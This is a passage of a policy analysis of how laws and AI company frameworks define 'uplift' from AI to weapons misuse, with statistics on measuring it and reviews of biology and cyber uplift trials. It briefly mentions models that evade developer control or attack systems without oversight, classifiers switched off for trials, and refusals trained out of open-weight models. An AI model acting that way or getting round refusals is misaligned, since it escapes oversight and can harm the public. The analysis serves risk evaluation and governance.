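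The difference is the better guide to harm, since the expected number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by p₁ − p₀. The ratio is useful because testers cannot let people attempt the real task. They use safer substitutes, which are often easier, and a difference measured on an easy task may greatly overstate the difference on a hard one. In the four-stage example, the ratio is 1.8 for both the single stage and the whole project, while the difference falls from 40 percentage points to 5. The ratio stays the same only if help at one stage leaves the chances at the others unchanged.

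The ratio is undefined if nobody succeeds unaided. If 60 percent of people succeed unaided, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, so a rule that requires a doubling could not cover any model tested on that task.

Neither measure shows how many people will try. Sandbrink suggests that AI assistants could make a laboratory task seem more achievable, so that more individuals and groups would attempt it. If 100 groups try with a 1 percent chance each, the expected number of successes is one. If a model raises the chance to 1.2 percent and the number of groups to 200, the expected number is 2.4. An experiment that assigns people to the task would show a risk ratio of 1.2 and miss most of the increase.

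"Substantially" could therefore refer to a ratio, a difference or a total number of successes. Company thresholds have the same ambiguity. OpenAI's threshold applies to a model that "enables" novices to create known threats, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If 1,000 novices made an attempt, the expected number of successes would be 0.1 or 1,000, respectively.

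### The choice of baseline

"Without the model" can mean without any AI, or without this model but with all the others. The second reading seems natural for a company deciding whether to release a new model, but it can let uplift accumulate unnoticed over successive releases, as a marginal-risk test for open models can. Suppose a rule covers only models that multiply novices' success rate by at least 1.5, and a developer compares each release with the previous one. If each release multiplies the rate by 1.2, the rule exempts them all. After five releases, the rate has risen by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, for example from 10 percent to about 25 percent.

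A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI measures help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic gives no baseline for its threshold on existing types of weapon, but for novel weapons it suggests using a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Those models include GPT-4, so help that GPT-4 could give would count as uplift under a 2021 baseline but not under a 2023 one.

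Fixed baselines become harder to reproduce over time. An experimenter recreating 2021 conditions today would have to give the control group a search engine without AI-written answers and find participants who had not already learned the subject from a chatbot. Also, once one model has passed the threshold, every equally helpful model will pass it too, so the result no longer shows which releases add to the risk.

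That is acceptable if the purpose is to decide which models need safeguards. The existence of one dangerous model is no reason to leave an equally dangerous one without safeguards, unless people can already use the first freely. The alternatives people already have matter much more if the purpose is to decide whether blocking one release would reduce the danger.

OpenAI's framework separates these two decisions. The capability threshold keeps its 2021 baseline, but the company may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to conclude that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The model's classification stays the same, but the least careful developer can still cause its rivals to lower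 their standards.

Anthropic has a similar worry about acting alone. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because it believes that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

### Exclusions for publicly available information

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act include a baseline in their definitions of catastrophic risk. These definitions determine which dangers a large developer's safety framework must address, but whether a model is covered by the laws still depends on its training compute.

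Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way it can do so is by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law excludes information that the public can get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

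The exclusion's last few words prevent the accumulation problem. A developer cannot discount its model's help by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same help, since that is also a foundation model. Each new release is compared with books, websites and other non-AI sources. However, the law sets no date for the comparison. If people post a chatbot's answers on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, even though a model wrote the text. The baseline could then rise as AI-written material spreads online.

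The exclusion is also narrower than it may appear, because it covers only information. Sandbrink points out that a language model can combine knowledge from many sources, adapt it to a beginner and raise problems that the user did not know to ask about. It may also convey some *tacit knowledge*, meaning practical know-how that people seldom write down. Some of this, such as small adjustments to a procedure, can be put into words, though manual skill mostly cannot. A model's advice on why a particular experiment failed might rely entirely on published facts, yet no public source would contain it in a substantially similar form. Even if a developer found every sentence of its model's answers on the web, the model could still provide a great deal of uplift.

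The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but its main clause replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. The new wording removes the need to decide what counts as expert level. But a chatbot that anyone can use is publicly available, and arguably so is its assistance. Unlike the exclusion, the new phrase does not specify that other foundation models must be ignored. A developer could therefore argue that the definition does not cover any help a rival's public model already gives, which would bring back the moving baseline.

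A court might reject this argument because it would make the exclusion's reference to foundation models largely pointless. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding the same words, "from a source other than a foundation model", to the main clause.

Neither text states how much assistance is too much. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they identify their thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, similarly describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. What counts as uplift in practice under both texts therefore depends heavily on what companies write.

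### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU Code

OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

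Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code describes the risk in broad terms and has developers set their own risk tiers. The table compares the wording on novices and weapons. The entry for Google DeepMind refers to the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Text | Who receives help | Task | Baseline | Amount of help |
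|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Non-experts | Design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons | Not stated | "Substantially" lowers the barrier |
| OpenAI, "High" threshold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" help that "enables" them |
| Anthropic, existing types of weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
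| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios that the company chooses | Not stated in the threshold | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | CBRN attacks or accidents | Not stated | Significantly lowers barriers or increases impact |

None of these texts gives a success rate, a difference or a ratio. OpenAI has the clearest baseline, while Anthropic describes the task more fully, because its threshold includes deploying the weapon as well as making it. A model that helped novices produce a dangerous substance but not use it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a calculation of total harm, which would include the number of attempts and the damage from each success, the quantities that developers know least about.

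OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novices are also narrower than the order, covering only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI explains that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it cannot fully study that risk outside a classified setting. It treats nuclear and radiological dangers as a subject for research and sets no formal threshold for them. A government could test for these dangers more easily than a company can.

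OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, repeats the threshold for novices from its earlier framework almost word for word as the second of three risk tiers. The earlier framework applied the threshold to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The later one applies it to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to California's level. If OpenAI applies the threshold in the same way under both, it may miss models that could help with an attack that kills a hundred people. Such an attack would be catastrophic under California law but well below the level of harm that the threshold originally addressed.

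A company's decision also depends on its testing and internal review, not just the wording of its threshold. OpenAI begins with automated tests that serve as proxies for real-world help and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached the threshold. It can then commission more expensive work, such as laboratory studies with human participants. An internal group weighs all the evidence in what the company calls a "holistic judgment" and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. A threshold based on uplift may therefore depend in practice on benchmark scores, unless somebody tests what people can do with the model.

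Companies sometimes apply a threshold more cautiously than its wording requires. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In effect, a model then counts as crossing the threshold unless the company can show that it does not provide the uplift. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers of models above the threshold make a strong argument that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This flexibility lets companies respond to new evidence, but two companies with identical results could reach different conclusions, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken its own rule.

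### The case for measuring uplift

Uplift is an attractive legal criterion because it measures how much a model changes the danger. Two models might get the same high score on a biology benchmark, even though one gives correct answers that novices can't put into practice and the other points out their mistakes and helps them finish the work. A benchmark rule would treat the two models alike, but an uplift rule could cover only the second.

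The same reasoning applies to models built in different ways. A small distilled model that helps novices as much as its teacher would have the same uplift, however little compute its training took. A very large model that adds nothing to what people can already do would have none, and restricting it would prevent no attacks of this kind. Uplift also gives a developer a fair way to answer the charge that its model is dangerous merely because it contains hazardous information. The developer can show that people do no better with the model than without it.

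These advantages depend on measuring the right people at the right task, and such experiments are slow and expensive. Even a perfect experiment on novices would not measure how much a model helps experts or the harm it can cause without a skilled user.

### Help to experts

There are fewer experts than novices, but each expert can do more damage. In the two cases from the earlier table, if a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent for 1,000 novices and from 30 to 45 percent for 20 experts, it adds 20 successful attacks by novices and three by experts. If each novice attack kills 10 people and each expert attack kills 1,000, the added attacks kill 200 people and 3,000 people respectively. These figures are invented, but they show how a definition limited to non-experts could miss most of the harm.

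Sandbrink relates this difference to two types of AI. Language models mainly make existing knowledge available to more people, which lowers the barrier to misuse. Biological design tools, such as models that design proteins, mainly extend what skilled people can do, so they could increase the maximum possible harm. Sandbrink describes many of these risks as speculative. The two types can also work together, for instance if a language model lets an unskilled person operate a design tool by typing ordinary sentences. Tests of each model alone might then show little help to novices, even if the two together help them a great deal.

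The order's definition may already cover some of these tools. Schuett and colleagues thought the tools were too narrow, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its comments on *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, argued that the largest ones qualify. Its main example was ESM3, a family of protein models released in June 2024. The largest has 98 billion parameters, and its developers trained the models on data from 2.78 billion proteins. The Center considered ESM3 applicable across a wide range of contexts because it can perform many tasks within biology, much as a language model performs many tasks involving language.

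This reading is plausible for breadth, but the evidence of danger is weaker. The Center noted that the developers had removed data on viruses and dangerous toxins when they trained an open version, which suggests that they saw some potential for misuse. That version has fewer than two billion parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition. The Center also acknowledged that no public study had assessed how much such models increase the risk. If the largest model is dangerous, it would fit the order's general wording about high performance at risky tasks better than the example about non-experts, since its main users are scientists. The order's list of examples is not exhaustive, so a regulator could cover the model under the general wording.

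Help to experts is also a form of uplift. The formulas for the difference and the ratio work for any group of people, and companies already have thresholds for skilled users. OpenAI has a higher "Critical" threshold for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new type of biological or chemical threat. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI research if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.

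A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. An earlier version of the policy referred to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat more closely.

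These thresholds still leave a gap for experts who want to make known weapons. The lowest CBRN tier in OpenAI's governance framework covers a model that provides "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". The next tier concerns novices, and the highest concerns novel threats and models that can complete the work themselves. A model that greatly helped a trained scientist to make an existing weapon, but was of little use to novices, would seem to belong in the lowest tier. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. The announcement does not establish how much the models had helped them, but a definition that counts only help to non-experts would exclude this help.

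SB 53 avoids the problem for language models because "expert-level" describes the assistance rather than the person who receives it, so a scientist and a student can both receive expert-level help.

Measuring uplift for experts is harder, especially with specialised biological models. Few people have the relevant skills, so a trial would struggle to recruit enough participants to detect even a large effect. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that tests of a chatbot usually check whether it gives novices access to information that experts already have, whereas a test of a design tool might create dangerous information that nobody had before. It also notes that testers can't always judge a biological design by looking at it, and that confirming it works could require risky laboratory experiments. The Center recommends testing with harmless substitutes and considering what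 a model can do in combination with other tools. A law can extend its definition to experts by changing a few words, but the government would then need secure facilities and strict rules for at least some of the tests.

### Models that act without a skilled user

Uplift is a natural measure for a chatbot that advises a novice, but less suitable for an agent, which can plan and carry out a long series of actions by itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which does not mention the user's skill. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

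On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it was developing. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

Uplift can still describe an attack that a person orders an agent to carry out. If a novice has almost no chance of breaking into a well-protected system without the agent, p₀ is close to zero and p₁ − p₀ is roughly p₁, the agent's own success rate. Testers can measure that rate without recruiting novices by giving the agent a goal and a realistic target. The risk ratio is much less useful here because dividing by a number close to zero gives an enormous result even for a weak agent. A novice whose chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a risk ratio of 1,000 but still almost always fails.

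Agents also weaken the connection between the number of malicious people and the number of attacks. One person could run many copies at once, so the number of attempts would depend largely on how much computing power that person could afford. A definition based on the success rate per person would not reflect this. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity comes closer, because it covers models that remove the bottlenecks to scaling up attacks.

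The same change could eventually happen in biology. Attackers who now need a large team with many skills might need fewer people if AI systems could plan experiments and operate laboratory robots. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology already covers a model that, given suitable equipment, could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

Uplift tests do not cover harm that nobody intends. If an agent breaks into an outside system while pursuing an innocent task, there is no attacker whose success rate could have improved. The order covered part of this danger in a separate example about models that evade human control. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act go further. Their definitions of catastrophic risk include cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, as well as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if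 a person did it. Both also cover a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

These dangers can arise before a model has any outside users. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at a "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. The pause followed the early results on Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have learned from a trial with novices whether the pause was necessary, because the concern was what the models might do during training.

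## What uplift experiments have found

No law or company policy states how much uplift is too much, but several research teams have tried to measure it. Their results vary greatly with the task. Two biology studies published in February 2026 gave novices many of the same AI models, most of them from mid-2025 or earlier. In one, the models made novices several times as accurate on computer-based tasks. In the other, novices with the models were no more likely to complete a long series of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

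### How an uplift trial works

The usual design is a randomised controlled trial, like those used to test drugs. Researchers recruit novices and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet but no AI, while the other group can use both. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare their success rates. People who choose to use AI might also be more motivated or more comfortable with technology, so without random assignment, researchers could mistake the effect of those traits for an effect of the model.

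Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe substitutes, such as written plans, test questions or laboratory work with harmless materials. Every substitute leaves out part of the real task. Someone who writes a good plan may be unable to carry it out, and work in a fully stocked laboratory does not test whether someone could obtain the materials.

Scorers should not know which group produced the results, because they might favor one group. Researchers register their main comparison in advance so that they can't choose the most striking result afterwards. They also have to keep the control group away from AI, including the AI-written answers in search results.

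Two early studies, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found no statistically significant difference between the results of people with and without AI models, meaning that chance could easily have produced the differences they measured. RAND compared plans for a biological attack that small teams wrote with and without the models of the time. OpenAI gave written tasks about biological threats to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and those who had GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average. Neither study tested whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory.

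### The Active Site laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They ran the trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so they were more like the people with "basic technical backgrounds" in company policies than the general public. The researchers assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone first received four hours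 of training in using such models.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two coordinators collected the samples and shuffled those from the two groups together before passing them to staff who did not know which group had made each one.

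The main outcome was whether participants completed the three middle tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Very few people in either group did.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent | 1.25 |
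| Growing cells, participants who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5 percent | 79.7 percent | 1.28 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the first risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore roughly compatible with any effect from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to models raising it from 6.6 to about 17 percent. If a rule covered any model that doubled novices' success rate, a regulator could not tell from this result whether it covered these models.

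The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. The group with models did better at four of the five tasks and reached the cell-growing goal about six days sooner on average. The difference in success at growing cells was just short of statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group.

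Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that the effect was positive. They added this estimate after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These results are consistent with the combined estimate and suggest that the models helped people to start tasks and get further through them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

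The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. People with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During the study, the people with access to models came to think less of their help, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

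The outcome surprised subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 27 percent of the group with models and 12 percent of the control group to finish the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They therefore expected risk to rise much more slowly than success in a laboratory trial, which matters to anyone deciding what "substantially" means.

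### What a trial of this size can detect

A trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants or if too few of them succeed. Statisticians call the chance of detecting an effect of a given size the trial's power, and they usually aim for at least 80 percent. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

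The figure 1.645 comes from allowing a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and 0.842 comes from the 80 percent power. To detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the calculation is:

n = 6.19 × 0.176 / 0.00436 ≈ 250

The Active Site trial had about 77 people per group, less than a third of that number. The table shows the number needed for other effects.

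| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 percent | 19.8 percent (three times as high) | About 80 |
| 6.6 percent | 13.2 percent (twice as high) | About 250 |
| 6.6 percent | 9.9 percent (1.5 times as high) | About 860 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent (twice as high) | About 1,800 |

The trial could therefore detect a tripling fairly reliably, but by the same approximation it had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 36 percent, for a doubling of the odds. They had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to finish, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a difference that large. The tasks were much harder than they had expected from pilot tests and expert advice.

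A regulator learns little about a model's safety from hearing only that such a trial found "no significant difference." Suppose the regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to double novices' success rate or to have no effect. A trial with 40 percent power will miss a true doubling 60 percent of the time, and if the model has no effect, it will find no significant difference 95 percent of the time. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50 percent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or 39 percent. With 250 people in each group, the probability would fall to 17 percent.

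In Active Site's full data, slightly fewer people finished with models than without, which counts against a large effect on completion, but their progress through individual steps suggests a modest benefit. Together, these results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a very large uplift in this kind of work, but they don't rule out an effect that many people would call substantial.

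### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reached a very different result with tasks done entirely on a computer. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

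The study had two cohorts. Ten people without a scientific background, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, worked through questions from six of the task sets over two months. The second cohort was 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program, most of whom did a single coding task. The researchers randomly assigned members of the larger cohort to a condition, while members of the smaller cohort alternated, doing one task with models and the next without.

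Alternation compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability matter less. But participants knew which condition came next, and something they learned from a model during one task could help them with a later control task, which would make the measured uplift too small. They were also paid by the hour with no reward for correct answers, so some may have tried less hard when working without AI, which would make the measured uplift too large. The smaller cohort answered many questions, but the results for those six task sets describe only ten people.

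The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate overall as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' average score rose from 5.1 percent without models to 27.7 percent with them, above the 22.2 percent that experts scored without AI. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31 percent for experts. The largest gain, from 16.7 to 77.8 percent, was on a coding task that involved designing pieces of DNA. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

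The interval for the headline figure is for an odds ratio, which is not the same as a risk ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues report that models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, which is about a fourfold increase in the odds but about a three-and-a-half-fold increase in accuracy. The two measures are close when success is rare and differ more when it is common. If half the control group succeeds, an odds ratio of 4.16 means that about 81 percent succeed with the model, a risk ratio of only 1.6. A law that referred to a "fourfold uplift" would need to specify the measure.

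The models made no difference in one task set, a long virology task for which all participants received the main scientific paper. Those without AI scored 58.2 percent, slightly more than the 53.4 percent of those with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants had less need of a model because they didn't have to search for the right source. The result also had other problems, including an omission from the instructions and some refusals by models. But if the explanation is right, a novice who already has good written sources may gain much less from a model than one who starts with a search engine.

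Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3 percent. Of the participants with models, 83 percent tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who checks an answer but can't tell whether it is right may replace a correct answer with a mistake.

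### Why the two results differ

The most obvious difference is physical skill. A person answering a question can copy a model's answer, but a person growing cells also has to keep them free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes skill rather than knowledge as the main barrier for untrained people in many biological tasks. Such skills are hard to teach through text, which may be why so many participants at Active Site turned to videos.

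The tasks also differed in length. Most questions in the computer-based study took at most an hour and a half, whereas the laboratory trial gave each person 156 hours to complete three difficult tasks. An early mistake could set a participant back by days. Scoring widened the difference between the studies. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, but Hong and colleagues counted a success in their main comparison only if a participant finished all three core tasks. Even if the 1.25-fold advantage in growing cells had applied to the whole workflow, it would have raised the completion rate only from 6.6 to about 8.3 percent. Detecting a change that small would take about 3,000 people in each group.

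Participants in both studies didn't get as much help from the models as they could have. In Active Site's study, 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a model might have spotted a problem that a novice could not describe. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

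*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two studies, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from the models than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience of biology changed the models' effect, but they could examine this only for growing cells, and none of their participants had much laboratory experience.

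Results from the UK government's testers fall between the two studies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment as a group with only the internet. The testers confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans used to develop their scoring were workable. The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for people without a model in those studies, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. More persistent people might also both use the model more and succeed more often.

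#### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

In a rough comparison of these studies, some of the benefit of using a model was lost each time the test came closer to real work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 43.8 percent by itself. Novices who could use o3 and other models scored 27.7 percent on a smaller selection of the questions. In the laboratory, a group with access to the same generation of models did not finish the core tasks more often than the control group.

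A regulator therefore can't convert a benchmark score into an amount of uplift. The scores did predict that models would help novices on written tests, but not how much of that help would carry over to laboratory work. The gap between the two may also change while the model stays the same, for example if novices get better at using AI or somebody builds software that watches their work and corrects them. In an article published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors raises this possibility, arguing that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world because many participants are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around it.

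Models now rarely get the low scores that could once reassure developers. Epoch AI found that models quickly saturated most public multiple-choice benchmarks of biological risk and outscored human experts, so developers now depend more on tests with human participants.

### Developers' own trials

Few developers had published such tests by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the participants with Claude showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter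 safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

A group of ten can reveal a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If none of ten people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because at that rate all ten would fail about 5 percent of the time. Scoring written plans in detail gives more information per person than a pass or fail, which partly makes up for the small numbers. But the results then depend on whether the scoring rules reflect what matters in practice.

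Anthropic has continued these trials, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's safety tests, lists two human uplift trials in biology. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced, but differences between small groups can come from the participants as easily as from the models.

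In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a trial of the company's first open-weight model, Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from China. An expert scored the plans on 14 weighted criteria. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one participant with Kimi K3, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of that group's total.

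Reflection AI acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novice attackers any material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group using the internet alone, so it could compare the two models but not measure how much either one helped. The many scores of zero suggest that five hours was too short, or the scoring too strict, for most people to show any progress. One of the 20 participants did make substantial progress.

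Beam's safeguards may also partly explain its low score. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. Users can train such refusals out of an open-weight model, so a trial that leaves them in place may miss much of the help a determined person could get. A gap in knowledge may also explain part of the difference, but knowledge tests gave mixed results. Beam answered 61 percent of questions about human pathogens correctly, the highest score among 13 open models and about twice the expert reference, and Kimi K3 answered 60 percent. But Kimi K3 scored 59.3 percent on general molecular biology, while Beam scored 48.5 percent.

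The trial fits Reflection AI's policy of judging marginal risk against comparable open models. On that narrower question, it is slight evidence that Beam is no riskier than Kimi K3. The company treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Trials in cyber security

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants of varying skill, half of whom could use AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they attempted three simulated attacks, each requiring a full chain of steps. The models included o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

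The results resemble those from the biology laboratory. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, so Aguirre and colleagues think AI mainly gave them the basic skills or the motivation to get started.

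An increase of 18 points would be large if real, but each group in the trial had about 78 people, spread across several skill levels. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in novices' true success rate from 20 to 38 percent, for example, a trial would need about 75 novices in each group. Almost everybody failed the harder attacks, so those results could not distinguish a model that helped a little from one that did not help at all.

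Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished also introduces a bias, because AI may have helped some weaker participants finish slowly instead of failing, which would make the speedup from AI look smaller than it was.

Unlike the Active Site trial, this one left the models' safeguards in place. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times. The result therefore describes what a novice could get from the models in the form available to the public. This is useful for judging a release, but it may understate the models' abilities.

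Cyber trials with human participants may also become less relevant as models act more independently. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best models in 2025 completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks without human help, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024.

### Mid-2025 results and late-2026 models

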